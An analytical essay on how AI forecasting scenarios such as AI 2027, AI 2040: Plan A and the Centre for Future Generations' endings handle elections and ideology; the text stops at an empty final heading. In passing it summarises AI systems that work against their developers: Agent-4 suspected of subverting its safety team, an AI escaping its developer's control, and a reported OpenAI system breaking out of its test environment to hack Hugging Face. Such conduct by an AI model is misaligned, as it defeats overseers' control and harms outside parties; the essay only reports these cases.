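# Why technical AI scenario exercises leave out elections and political ideology

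## What scenario exercises are and how they choose what to vary

A scenario exercise is a structured account of one or more possible futures. Military planners, oil companies and governments have used such exercises since the 1950s to prepare for events they could not forecast, and researchers who study advanced AI have since adopted them. The best known of the AI exercises, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a forecast written as a story. It goes through 2027 month by month and estimates how much AI systems speed up the search for better algorithms, from threefold in January to about fiftyfold by September. The President of the United States makes several of the decisions that shape the story, but he has no name or party. The story also mentions an "opposition party" without identifying it. The Vice President is unnamed too, though JD Vance, who holds that office,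 has read the story, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

### Four forms

*AI 2027* is a narrative, which describes a future as a chain of events. The form is good for causal detail because writers have to specify what leads to what. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote theirs by repeatedly asking "what would happen next", and they scrapped the draft and started again many times. Where a narrative has more than one ending, the endings diverge at a branch point, a single event that could go either way. The weakness of the form is that detail makes a scenario more persuasive. Montgomery and Nelson (2020) point out in *The Rise of the Futurists* that people tend to find a scenario more likely the more events it contains, although each added event can only make the whole chain less probable.

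A matrix leaves out most of that detail to cover a wider range of futures. The people making it pick two uncertainties, give each two values and combine them to get four futures. Each uncertainty they deliberately vary is called an axis. The aim is to show a decision-maker how the same plan would fare in each future, without predicting which one will happen.

In a tabletop exercise, people play governments, companies or AI systems, and a facilitator decides what follows from their moves. This format is suited to studying how people behave when others act against them, and to teaching the players. Intelligence Rising, a game about an AI race, serves both purposes, according to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), which draws on 43 sessions of the game. A game can also reveal problems that nobody was looking for. Montgomery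 and Nelson cite Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, which exposed conflicts between state and federal authorities and a shortage of hospital capacity.

Researchers use quantitative models to estimate the size of effects. They write the links between variables as equations or probabilities, change the inputs and see how much the result changes. Planners often combine these models with stories, and according to Montgomery and Nelson, most research centres funded by the US government combine scenarios with computer models and game theory.

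Politics could enter a narrative at a branch point, a matrix as an axis, or a model as a parameter, but only if the designers decide beforehand to include it. Tabletop exercises are looser, since a player can bring in an angry Congress even if the designers didn't think of one.

### The standard method

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, made scenarios a planning tool in the 1950s. Millett (2014) writes in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* that Kahn laid out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, which convinced the US Air Force that different sequences of events could end very differently. The scenarios resembled the synopsis of a play or film. Even then, the choice of what to vary was lopsided. Montgomery and Nelson cite a finding that 90 per cent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, a highly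 unlikely way for a war to start.

Corporate planners took up the technique from the late 1960s, a history that Fosbrook (2017) reconstructs from archives in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*. Royal Dutch/Shell made it famous because its planners had prepared the company's managers for something like the 1973 oil crisis. The best first-hand account is *Scenarios* (1985) by Pierre Wack, the economist who ran that work. It describes a craft that he and his colleagues learned by getting it wrong. Consultants later turned that craft into a set procedure. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, still call the approach that descends from Kahn and Wack the standard one. According to *The Current state of scenario development* (2007), the approach's two-axis matrix became so dominant that most practitioners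 did not know that more than two dozen other techniques existed.

A scenario exercise begins with a list of drivers, the forces that could shape the future. Foresight teams commonly fill the list from a checklist such as STEEP (social, technological, economic, environmental and political) or PESTLE (political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental). Both include politics, so a team that works from either has to consider it at the start, and if the finished scenarios contain no politics, the team removed it along the way. A team that used no checklist may have overlooked it instead. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a recent exercise by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, started from 25 parameters, including the 2024 US presidential election and a public backlash against AI.

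Next the team separates what is already settled from what is open. Wack called the settled part "predetermined elements", meaning events that have happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. For example, after heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, people know the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares several days after that.

Wack applied the same idea to governments. His team looked at Iran's oil reserves and its need for revenue and concluded that Iran would stop expanding production and press for higher prices, whatever else happened. In his view, this had nothing to do with hostility to the West: "If we were Iranian, we would behave the same way." This was good analysis for the next few years, but Shell's charts of Iranian production ran to 1985, and the Shah fell in 1979. The strikes and the revolution cut Iran's output for reasons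 that could not be inferred from its oil reserves.

Whatever authors treat as settled will be identical in every scenario, and readers seldom see that choice being made. Burt and Wright, in *Pre-determined elements in the business environment*, remark that this side of Wack's work has received little attention. AI exercises also include features that don't fit Wack's division, because authors neither expect nor vary them but simply stipulate them. In July 2026 the group behind *AI 2027* published a plan that would, as Axios reported, delay superintelligence (AI better than the best humans at every cognitive task) until 2040. The plan depends on a joint regulatory regime with China, proposed by what the blog post *Introducing Plan A* calls a "hypothetical wise statesman president". Stipulation is legitimate in a proposal, whose authors want to show what a willing government could do. But three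 presidential elections, in 2028, 2032 and 2036, fall before the plan's 2040 date.

The team then ranks the remaining uncertainties by how much difference each would make. CFG's first filter, which it called decision relevance, was of this kind. It tested whether a change in a parameter would alter large investments, international agreements or research priorities. The second filter kept parameters from the middle of the causal chain and set aside those too far "upstream", which act through other parameters, or too far "downstream", which follow from them. Nine parameters remained, including automated AI research, a method of alignment (making AI systems pursue their developers' goals) that still works on very capable systems, powerful models that anyone can download, and an escalating rivalry between the United States and China.

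CFG left out the presidential election because it was upstream of other parameters. It wrote that the new administration's policies would be "highly influential", but mainly through export controls, the release of downloadable models and the likelihood of a race with China. Such a filter makes sense, because a parameter that mostly measures the same thing as another adds work without adding a new future. But it also hides common causes. If an election shifts both the release of models and the rivalry with China, the two are linked, and a grid that varies them independently can't show the link. Timing may also have played a part, since the project ran from August 2024 to April 2025 and the election was decided partway through. However, CFG's stated reason was that the election was upstream, which would exclude the 2028 election too.

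The team then turns the top two or three uncertainties into axes. Wack first tried this in 1970 for Shell's French company, crossing the availability of natural gas (large or small) with the French state's oil policy (unchanged or liberalised). One of the two axes in Shell's earliest experiment with the matrix was therefore political. France at that time favoured national companies and held down Shell's market share, and membership of the European Community might have forced it to stop.

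A scenario exercise can usually vary only two or three things, because each added axis multiplies the number of scenarios. Two axes with two values each make four scenarios, and three make eight. Wack found that writing four in the detail of a normal plan would nearly quadruple the work, and he later judged the six that Shell produced in 1972 "far too many". His second *Scenarios* article (1985) opens with another set of six, by a well-known futurist, which he found beautifully written and impenetrable. To be included, politics has to be one of those two or three axes, and in an exercise about AI, the pace of progress and the difficulty of alignment are also strong candidates. CFG varied more by using a technique called morphological analysis. It treated its nine parameters as yes-or-no switches, which allows 512 combinations, threw out the implausible or irrelevant ones and grouped the rest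 into about ten scenarios.

A team can still make a political judgement when it decides which combinations to discard. CFG discarded every combination in which the United States and China escalate their AI rivalry before AI has automated AI research, because it assumed that governments would not treat AI as such a pressing matter of national security until then. That assumption may be right, but it means that in these scenarios conviction or the hope of winning votes is not enough for a government to start an arms race.

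Wack would probably not have thought a missing axis mattered much. He came to see the French matrix as a failure because crossing obvious uncertainties had produced obvious and conflicting advice. Studying the actors one at a time did help, and the stories his team wrote afterwards are full of politics. The 1972 set included a future in which oil stayed plentiful, which the team nicknamed the "three-miracles" scenario. One of the miracles was that producing countries would happily run down their only resource to suit their customers. Wack included the scenario to show managers how absurd it was. Montgomery and Nelson ask for the same discipline in AI scenarios when they warn against "heroic assumptions about technology, organizations, or politics". For the 1973 set, Wack's team sorted governments into those that would leave the crisis to the market and those that would manage it themselves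 (*dirigiste*). It expected West Germany to lean towards the market and France towards the state.

No more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios. Wack also concluded from this that scenarios change minds only when they address the reader's deepest concerns. Writers who follow that advice will vary things their readers worry about and can influence. A safety team at an AI company can work on alignment but has very little influence over election results, so scenarios written for that team would vary alignment and leave elections out.

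The last step is to test policies against the finished set of scenarios. Shell asked its main operating companies to judge their current strategies against two of the disruptive scenarios, with a milder one as a check. In 1973 it added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much the company would regret having prepared too soon. A policy is called robust if it does acceptably well in all the scenarios considered, so the result depends on which scenarios are included. For example, if a president set up safety testing for AI models by executive order, the arrangement might hold up whether AI progress is fast or slow and whether alignment is easy or hard, and so pass in all four cells of a matrix. But the next president could quickly revoke the order, and the test would miss that risk if every cell assumed the same government.

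### Elections and ideology as separate variables

"Politics" covers at least two kinds of variable, meaning things that an exercise could allow to come out differently. Electoral variables are who holds office, by what margin and until when, such as which party wins the White House in 2028. Ideological variables are what officeholders, their party or the public believe about markets, the state, China, technology or risk, such as whether the governing party sees advanced AI mainly as a race to win or as a danger to contain.

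Elections and shifts in political ideology often coincide, so they are easy to treat as one variable, but one can happen without the other. Joe Biden defeated Donald Trump in 2020 but kept most of Trump's tariffs on Chinese goods. François Mitterrand won the French presidency in 1981 and nationalised banks and large industrial firms, then turned to austerity in 1983 with years of his term left. Policy is only a rough guide to ideology, though. Pressure on the franc drove Mitterrand's turn to austerity, and how far his beliefs changed with it is open to argument. An exercise can likewise include one variable without the other. Shell's 1973 scenarios varied how far governments trusted markets, and elections play no part in Wack's account of them.

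A scale with four steps makes it possible to compare exercises on this point. It applies to each variable separately.

- **Absent.** Governments may act, but nothing in the exercise concerns who holds office or what they believe.
- **Background event.** An election or a shift in opinion takes place with a single result, and the main course of events does not depend on it. In one ending of *AI 2027* the Vice President wins in 2028 and the country stays on its course.
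- **Outcome that can vary.** Politics can come out in more than one way, depending on what else happens. Intelligence Rising reaches this step, since an election during play can hand the presidency to the other party.
- **Axis.** The authors vary politics on purpose, so that the scenarios differ along it, as Shell did with market-minded and *dirigiste* governments.

Background events are hardest to distinguish from outcomes, because a vivid election scene can look like variation. An election is an outcome if the exercise is designed to allow another winner and something later would change if that winner took office.

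## What published AI scenarios do with elections and ideology

Written scenarios are the easiest exercises to place on this scale, because they have to specify which government does what, and when. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has published two, *AI 2027* and *AI 2040: Plan A*. CFG has published five, each with two endings. These are prominent examples, not a census of the field. The two groups' scenarios are also not independent, because Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland commented on CFG's drafts, and CFG used the estimates of computing power from *AI 2027* as an upper limit for its own. An omission shared by both groups is therefore weaker evidence about the field than two separate omissions would be.

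### AI 2027

*AI 2027* has two endings, which diverge at a committee vote. By October 2027 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, depends on an AI system called Agent-4 for its research. The company's safety researchers suspect Agent-4 is working against them. After someone leaks their memo about it to the *New York Times*, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind. In the "race" ending the committee votes 6–4 to carry on, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, and most people end up far better off than they had expected.

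Only two committee members need to change sides to turn one result into the other. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't identify them or explain what changed their minds. They wrote the race ending first and added the other because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. They say the committee slows down because of public pressure and fear of misalignment. But events are the same in both endings until the vote, so the public is just as angry in the ending where the committee carries on.

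The scenario varies the committee's vote but keeps the administration the same, although a change of government could easily have been part of the story. Some of the committee's members are government employees, and if the other party held the White House, they might be different people or have different instructions. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, call stopping AI their top priority that month. A president from that party might have appointed committee members who shared that view, or closed the project without asking a committee.

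For most of the story, the public dislikes AI but has little effect on its development. Twenty-five per cent of Americans approve of OpenBrain in July 2027 and 60 per cent disapprove. The White House, aware of this, offers job training and unemployment insurance, points to the booming stock market and then concentrates on beating China. In the race ending, China offers major concessions that November in return for a pause. Most Americans want to negotiate, but the President agrees with OpenBrain's leaders that there is no reason to stop while America is winning.

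In AI 2027, the President never has to face voters over any of this. The scenario omits the midterm elections of November 2026, moving from a 10,000-person protest in Washington in late 2026 to a new AI model in January 2027. According to a footnote, Congress is too slow, too divided or too deferential to the President, and too poorly informed to stop OpenBrain. Congress may always be slow, but how divided or deferential it is depends a good deal on which party controls it, and the midterms decide which party does.

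The race ending also includes no presidential election in 2028, which is defensible given the scenario's timeline. AI 2027 says that December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their own future. By mid-2028, officials almost always accept the recommendations of Agent-5, the successor to Agent-4, so it would hardly matter which candidate won.

An early date for superintelligence is a good reason to leave out the next election, but not to leave out ideology. If everything is decided by the end of 2027, the beliefs of the president already in office matter more. In February 2027 an official raises the possibility of nationalising OpenBrain, but the President holds off because his advisers from the tech industry warn that it would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". A president who distrusted large companies might have gone ahead,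 and one who feared AI more than China might have accepted the pause that November.

In the group's more recent *Plan A*, superintelligence would have arrived later, in 2030, if the American and Chinese governments had not acted decisively. The winner of the 2028 election would be in office by then.

The slowdown ending does include the 2028 campaign. In March the Vice President is trailing badly while running on the administration's record of preventing a dangerous superintelligence. His rivals' platforms are similar, and every candidate promises to provide some kind of safety net for people who lose their jobs, be tough on OpenBrain's leaders, and beat China while staying safe. By May both parties promise a basic income to anyone who loses a job. In July the United States and China reach a peace agreement, which lifts the Vice President in the polls. He leads by five points in September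 and wins easily in November.

Kokotajlo and colleagues thought carefully about how AI could affect this election. The committee controls an AI that could be the best campaign adviser in the world, and few of its members support the opposition candidate. It still gives both major parties equal access, partly out of idealism and partly for fear of a whistleblower. The scenario has much less detail on how the election could change AI policy. At town halls, the Vice President's opponent argues that Congress should control the AIs instead of an unelected committee. The Vice President answers that Congress would be too slow, and most voters accept this.

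If he had lost, the agreement with China would probably have survived, because it was designed not to depend on later leaders' goodwill. Both countries are replacing their AI chips with new ones that can run only AIs that comply with the treaty. The two sides' AI systems together design the AI that enforces the treaty, and it puts the treaty above any later orders. A new president who disliked the agreement would have had little time to stop the chip replacement, which began in August and was due to take several months.

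The candidates do disagree about who should control America's own AIs, and the stakes are enormous. In the years after the election, the government runs a superintelligent surveillance system, and a "tiny circle of people" controls the AIs that do almost all the work. Congress would have had that control if the opponent had won and kept his word. But the authors give the winner an easy victory, so the election stays a background event.

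AI 2027 gives China's leader a clearer ideology than it gives the American president. The General Secretary has long wanted industrial strength, hopes to avoid what he sees as American "post-industrial decadence" and distrusts software companies. In mid-2026 hawks in the Communist Party persuade him to commit fully to AI, and he begins to nationalise Chinese AI research. Without this change, DeepCent would be less of a threat and the argument for racing would be weaker.

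Readers have to infer the President's beliefs from his decisions. In the slowdown ending, an AI adviser sets out three strategies for dealing with China: do nothing, race hard or make a deal. The President chooses to race, under the slogan "We win, they lose", which the scenario attributes to the investor Marc Andreessen. A different president might have chosen to make a deal then, five months before the AIs negotiated one.

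Politics of this kind is better described as "consequential but fixed" than by any of the four steps. The plot depends on it, so it is more than a background event, but it can come out only one way, so it isn't an outcome that can vary.

### AI 2040: Plan A

*Plan A* gives the 2028 campaign a larger role. Both candidates face constant questions about AI and respond with increasingly dramatic ideas. According to a summary by the company SmarterX, the scenario presents them with five plans.

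With two candidates and five plans, *Plan A* could have branched on the election by having each candidate choose a different plan. It does not, because it is written as a recommendation. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that it is deliberately optimistic about the government's choices and "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". Under that assumption, whoever wins adopts the recommended policy. The election is therefore a background event here too, but this is weaker evidence of a blind spot than the same treatment in a forecast such as *AI 2027*.

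*Plan A* is optimistic only about the United States. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027* who also wrote parts of *Plan A*, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while its rivals have to behave believably. The authors therefore put a lot of work into explaining why China would agree to joint regulation. China also worries that things are moving too fast, and an enforced tie would suit it because it is losing the race. They didn't have to explain why the United States would agree, though a president would need reasons to propose the deal and a party willing to support it. *AI 2027* has a similar imbalance between its Chinese and American leaders.

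The politics of the 2030s is a harder problem, because by then AI is producing enormous wealth and someone has to decide who gets it. In the scenario, American voters choose a "citizen's dividend", which starts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. Alexander asks where the political will for such measures would come from, and says readers could be forgiven for some scepticism. The scenario's explanation is that voters, politicians and journalists will rely on AI forecasters they trust, which can show convincingly that the recommended policies will work and that the alternatives are terrible.

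This treats ideological conflict mainly as a shortage of reliable information. Some of it probably is, and better forecasts would help with that part. But two voters who accept the same forecast can still disagree about whether people should receive money without working for it, or whether a government should share control of its technology with China. Extreme wealth would make the first disagreement easier to settle but might not help with the second. *Plan A* requires both disagreements to end the way it recommends, so ideology affects the outcome but is held fixed.

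A reader who replied to the AI Futures Project's announcement admired the scenario's detail and asked the authors to list their political assumptions. The reader thought the scenario assumes that American leaders will think like the AI safety community by 2028. Those leaders would have to believe in a race to superintelligence and see AI policy as inseparable from relations with China, whereas politicians today treat the two as separate issues.

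The reader also thought that one likely policy was missing, a government takeover of the AI companies. The reader argued that if AI is the main campaign issue and voters dislike the companies, candidates will try to outdo each other, and a takeover will beat any milder proposal. The reader gave no polling to support this. Still, neither of the group's scenarios explores how an election could change AI policy in this way, with candidates choosing a policy because it wins votes, whether or not anyone in the AI safety community had recommended it.

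### The Centre for Future Generations' ten endings

The scenarios in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* vary much more than those of the AI Futures Project. The Centre sorts them by the speed of AI progress (rapid, because AI automates its own research, or gradual) and by whether a single dominant actor controls advanced AI or several compete. Neither criterion concerns elections or ideology, but political differences appear in each scenario's assumptions and events.

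| Scenario | Where the two endings diverge | Elections and new US presidents | What governments believe about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | A last, enormous training run disappoints or succeeds | One ending has a newly elected president | It won't give anyone a decisive military edge |
| Big AI | US limits on open models apply at home or reach into Europe | None | It transforms the economy but doesn't decide wars |
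| Diplomacy | Researchers learn to detect deception by AI, or AI becomes harder to inspect | Both endings have a new president | Washington is split between fear of AI and fear of China |
| Arms race | China invades Taiwan or blockades it | None | It could decide military superiority |
| Take-off | AI remains broadly friendly to people or turns against them | One ending has emergency elections in many countries | Leadership is worth more than careful safety testing |

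The last column contains an exception to the claim that technical scenarios leave out ideology. In Arms race, the belief that AI could determine military superiority is a baseline assumption, which leads both the United States and China to set up large state-backed projects. In Plateau, progress stalls, policymakers conclude that AI won't be decisive in war, and most talk of an arms race fades.

Governments also differ in how much they trust companies. In Arms race, the US government brings the three leading American labs into government-owned data centres. In Take-off, it supports private "national champions" because a state-run project would be too cumbersome. Shell's 1973 scenarios divided governments in much the same way. On the four-step scale, ideology in these scenarios counts as an outcome that can vary.

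In the five scenarios, beliefs about AI usually belong to a whole government, and often to both rival governments at once. None of the scenarios starts from a disagreement between political parties. Beliefs also tend to follow the technology, so governments want to race when AI looks powerful and lose interest when it disappoints. Real governments sometimes keep a belief after the evidence for it has weakened, or adopt one before there is much evidence, because their voters or donors like it.

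The scenario *Diplomacy* comes closest to depicting a political contest. In February 2029 an American company, EthosAI, asks the American and Chinese governments to ban models above a certain capability. The President convenes a council of advisers, who are deeply divided. After an accident in which an AI escaped its developer's control, one camp sees AI as the greatest threat to national security, while the other still sees China as the main adversary. Their disagreement is ideological, and either camp could have won.

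The President compromises instead. He and his Chinese counterpart restrict public releases of more capable models but let development continue in private. The two endings diverge for a technical reason, although the plot already offered an ideological branch point. In one, a breakthrough lets researchers detect whether an AI is being deceptive. In the other, developers adopt designs that no longer express their reasoning in language people can read.

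In two other scenarios, the ending depends on a government decision. In Big AI, the decision is whether Washington tries to impose its limits on open models outside the United States. In Arms race, the Chinese president chooses between an invasion and a blockade. CFG added the less violent ending after experts suggested that countries might act with more restraint than the first draft assumed. In both scenarios the same leader could make either choice, and CFG doesn't consider whether a different leader would be more likely to make one of them.

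Elections play an even smaller part in the scenarios. Seven of the ten endings run past January 2029, when a new presidential term begins. Three mention a new American president, and none mentions a party. In the Plateau ending called Decentralised mayhem, the new president calls AI crime "the new frontier of terrorism", but governments have already passed laws in response to it. In Take-off, the leading American company releases a system in November 2028 that can replace nearly every remote worker. CFG doesn't mention the presidential election held that month.

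The scenarios also leave out European elections, although the authors work in Brussels and write mainly for policymakers. They mention neither France's presidential election in 2027 nor the European Parliament election in 2029, even in scenarios where relations between Brussels and Washington break down.

The Diplomacy ending called Unstable pause may be the best example in the set of political turnover weakening an agreement. In July 2031 the head of the leading American company asks a "newly inaugurated" president to reconsider the restrictions agreed with China. After weeks of consultation, the administration approves a twelve-month trial of powerful research agents in secure government facilities, and Beijing follows within days.

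CFG instead attributes the decision to competition between great powers, and nothing in the scenario indicates that the previous president would have refused. The mid-2031 inauguration is also odd, because presidential terms begin in January 2029 and January 2033. A new president between those dates would require a death, a resignation or a removal, and the scenario mentions none. Most likely, someone needed a new president at that point in the story and didn't check when terms begin.

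CFG's methodology helps to explain how elections got this role. It counts a misuse of AI as large-scale if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage or a shift of more than 3 per cent in an election outcome. Elections thus enter one of the nine core parameters as something AI might damage. When CFG dropped the 2024 presidential race, it removed the possibility that an election might change AI policy. *AI 2027* also treats elections only as something AI might affect. In its scenario, a committee works hard to keep AI from distorting an election, but the result does not change what happens next.

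CFG also defined a public backlash very narrowly, as more than 70 per cent of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress completely. A party can win an election in a single country with the support of far fewer people, who want something much milder. Even if CFG had kept this parameter, it would have missed most of the ways voters influence policy.

The result of the 2024 US election still affected the scenarios. CFG revised its drafts during the project to account for Donald Trump's re-election campaign, among other events. Relations between the United States and Europe deteriorate in Diplomacy, Arms race and Take-off, and in Arms race the United States also withdraws some of its support for Ukraine and makes overtures to Russia. These developments look like one administration's foreign policy extended into the future. In Wack's terms, CFG treated them as predetermined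 rather than uncertain. Transatlantic cooperation does improve in Diplomacy, but because of an AI accident, not a new government.

### A story that turns on an election

Some writers outside technical AI circles do include elections in their scenarios. In a story by New Consensus, an American policy organisation, millions of Americans lose their jobs to AI while hurricanes, wildfires and floods devastate communities. The Democratic candidates offer modest reforms, and the Republicans talk about the border. Voters reject both and elect Park, a 46-year-old General Motors engineer running as an independent, who promises to rebuild the American economy on the scale of a world war effort.

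In the New Consensus scenario, AI changes what voters want, and voters then change the government. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the first half of that process in some detail, with job losses, protests and falling approval ratings, but in their story no new party takes power as a result. The New Consensus scenario is less informative about AI, which appears as a cause of unemployment and not as a technology that might escape control. It is also advocacy, and although the election affects what happens next, there is no version in which Park, the candidate with the big programme, loses.

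This comparison also shows that a narrative scenario can make an election important, and the game Intelligence Rising shows that an exercise about advanced AI can too. *AI 2027* and CFG's scenarios could have done something similar with the material they had. *AI 2027* includes an opponent who wants to transfer control of superintelligence to Congress, and in CFG's scenarios a president's advisers disagree over whether to fear AI or China.

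The claim that technical scenarios leave politics out is therefore too broad, at least for these examples. Their governments make consequential decisions, and in CFG's scenarios they also hold different beliefs. But the scenarios almost never vary who makes the decisions. Elections take place, or are due, and AI policy continues as if the same people were still in office.

| Exercise | Date | Axes or branch point | Elections | Ideology |
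|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, race ending | April 2025 | Committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | Absent | Consequential but fixed |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, slowdown ending | April 2025 | Committee votes 6–4 to slow down | Background event | Consequential but fixed |
| AI Futures Project, *Plan A* | July 2026 | None: the authors stipulate the policy | Background event | Consequential but fixed |
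| Centre for Future Generations, ten endings | 2025 | Speed of progress; concentration of development | Background event in some endings, absent in others | Outcome that can vary |
| New Consensus, story of President Park | Undated | None: a single storyline | Consequential but fixed | Consequential but fixed |

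## The view that AI capabilities and alignment matter more than who governs

One defence of these scenarios is that they vary the right factors. An exercise can vary only a few, and the outcome may depend more on how capable AI becomes, how soon, and how hard it is to align than on who wins an election.

### How AI could dwarf everything else

Kokotajlo stated this view most boldly in his August 2026 interview with Lawfare. He said that AI becomes so important that "everything else just sort of gets steamrolled by it", and the history of the world becomes the history of AI. He was explaining why *AI 2027*, a forecast about one technology, is also a projection for the whole world. Elections are presumably part of the "everything else", though he wasn't discussing them.

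People who hold this view expect AI progress to speed up once AI systems can do AI research, until they outperform people at every task, including warfare and administration. They argue that if nobody controls those systems, no government can enforce its decisions, so it makes no difference which party holds office. They also see the differences between party platforms as small compared with the risk of extinction. Kokotajlo puts this loss of control first on his list of five problems, ahead of concentrated power, a third world war, lost jobs and terrorists with bioweapons.

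Elections could also lose their influence while people are still in charge. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, points out that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed, and that someone with a vast AI workforce might get around them. Qureshi, who presents Hadshar's view for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, writes that the most important political question might be whether elections continue to matter. An exercise that varied only the winner would take for granted the influence of elections, which Hadshar thinks is at risk.

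AI companies have a practical reason to distinguish scenarios by technical factors. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* describes a research programme meant to cover scenarios ranging from those where safety turns out to be easy to those where it is extremely difficult. A company deciding which safety methods to study needs to know how each would perform across that range, and knowing the president's party would help very little with that.

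Who governs can matter even if the outcome depends heavily on how hard alignment is. If alignment is easy, even a careless race may produce AI systems that do what their developers want. If it is practically impossible, humans can keep control only if governments stop anyone from building superintelligence. If the difficulty is somewhere in between, success depends on time and care, and governments can allow more of both by slowing development or less by racing. People who expect alignment to be hard therefore have more reason than optimists to ask who will be in government, unless they think no government could slow development.

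Kokotajlo told Lawfare that a race to superintelligence would most likely end in loss of control. He wants people to build it eventually, but more slowly and carefully. If he is right, much of the difference between a good outcome and a bad one depends on the decision to race or slow down.

*AI 2027* has this structure too. Alignment is equally hard in both endings, but the company fixes the underlying problem in the slowdown ending and applies a superficial patch in the race ending. In Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*, a podcast recorded when the scenario came out, Kokotajlo said the result is very good or very bad for most people "depending on who controls the AI basically". Nobody controls it in the race ending, but the oversight committee does in the slowdown ending. He singled out the president among the committee's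 members, so solving alignment makes it more important who the president is.

Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a later interview with him. The winner of the 2028 election takes office on 20 January 2029, so about half of Kokotajlo's probability falls before the next president could act. Seth Herd, who writes about AI risk, emphasises the period after the inauguration. In *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* (Herd, 2026), he notes that the most careful forecasts put much of the probability in the 2029–2033 presidential term.

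### Pressures that any government would face

Even if governments make the decisive choices, their politics may not matter much if every government would choose the same way. Wack reasoned this way about Iran, and the same reasoning can be applied to the United States, where rivals and accidents would put similar pressure on a president from either party.

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends that scenario writers ask "Is the world in equilibrium?", meaning whether every actor has already taken the actions that best serve its interests, given what the others are doing. A scenario fails this test if a government passes up an obvious advantage for no stated reason. The question helps guard against wishful thinking. For example, somebody who proposes a treaty on AI safety may forget that the countries signing it will look for ways out. But the question also leads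 writers to give party politics less attention, since a rival's lead is the same size whoever is US president.

Kokotajlo expects this pressure to become intense. He told 80,000 Hours that governments are already taking notice of AI and will eventually see a rival's "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, as a threat to their existence. He compared this to a hostile neighbour's nuclear programme, but said the fear could be even greater. Vice President Vance described the same pressure in an interview quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*. When asked about pausing AI, he said he didn't know, and wondered "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" A Democratic president would face the same question.

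Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander's blog post presenting the scenario, extends convergence to rival governments. In his summary, the arms race leads both the United States and China to cut corners on safety and pursue full automation over public objections. If competition can make a democracy and a one-party state behave alike, it could surely make Democrats and Republicans behave alike too.

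Accidents and near misses could have a similar effect. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* describes several "Mythos moments" that persuade the US government that events are getting out of control, a reference to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking abilities. Herd takes the real episode as evidence that officials respond once a danger looks concrete. In his post on the primaries, he writes that the government acted "immediately and strongly, if capriciously" when reports of the model's abilities emerged. He compares the earlier inaction to January 2020, shortly before governments changed course on COVID. National security agencies, whose job is to look for such threats and report them to the president, also remain in place when the presidency changes hands.

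Public opinion could push both parties the same way. Herd cites a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute in which concern about AI exceeded excitement by three to one and respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by roughly ten to one. Differences between the two parties' supporters were negligible.

All this is good evidence that any future government will take AI seriously. It is much weaker evidence about what that government will do, because fear of a rival can support opposite policies. The five plans in *AI 2040* illustrate this well:

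- **Plan D** is to race as fast as possible.
- **Plan C** is to slow down by a few months for safety while keeping a lead over China, which Kokotajlo put at about six months.
- **Plan B** is to slow down and also hold China back, by means that range from strict export controls to sabotage and military strikes.
- **Plan A** is to agree a slowdown with China that each side can verify.
- **Plan S** is to shut development down.

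A president could defend any of these by pointing to the same Chinese laboratories. Kokotajlo doesn't expect the facts to determine which plan is chosen either. In July 2026, an OpenAI system broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He then lowered his estimate of the chance of Plan D from 30 to 20 per cent and raised that of Plan A from 15 to 18 per cent. The accident made Plan D, the default, less likely, as the convergence argument predicts. But only three of the ten percentage points went to Plan A, and the two plans together have a probability of 38 per cent.

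Leaders also misread or ignore their countries' interests. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's advice thought the equilibrium question "goes out the window" with someone like Donald Trump, citing his tariffs and incoherent export controls. The reader was sure that a public insult from Xi Jinping about America's progress in AI would shift American policy a great deal, even though it would barely change either country's incentives. The reader of *Plan A* who asked for its political assumptions made a similar complaint in a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement. China is America's most important foreign policy challenge, the reader wrote, but that has not stopped Washington from going to war with Iran or intervening in Venezuela.

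The AI Futures Project accepts in a footnote that actors sometimes fail to pursue their interests, through ignorance or poor coordination, and asks only that writers make the reason explicit. A president's ideology could be such a reason. The group also suggests testing a plan by asking "what if?" questions, such as what happens if alignment is harder than expected, or if a company's chief executive secretly wants to be a dictator. Writers could just as easily ask what happens if the other party wins an election.

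*Introducing Plan A* itself mentions a case in which successive presidents did not converge on the same policy. Alexander warns that arms control agreements tend to break down, noting that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Barack Obama's administration negotiated that deal in 2015 and Trump left it in 2018, though both presidents faced the same Iranian nuclear programme and said they wanted to keep Iran from getting a bomb.

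### The price of another axis

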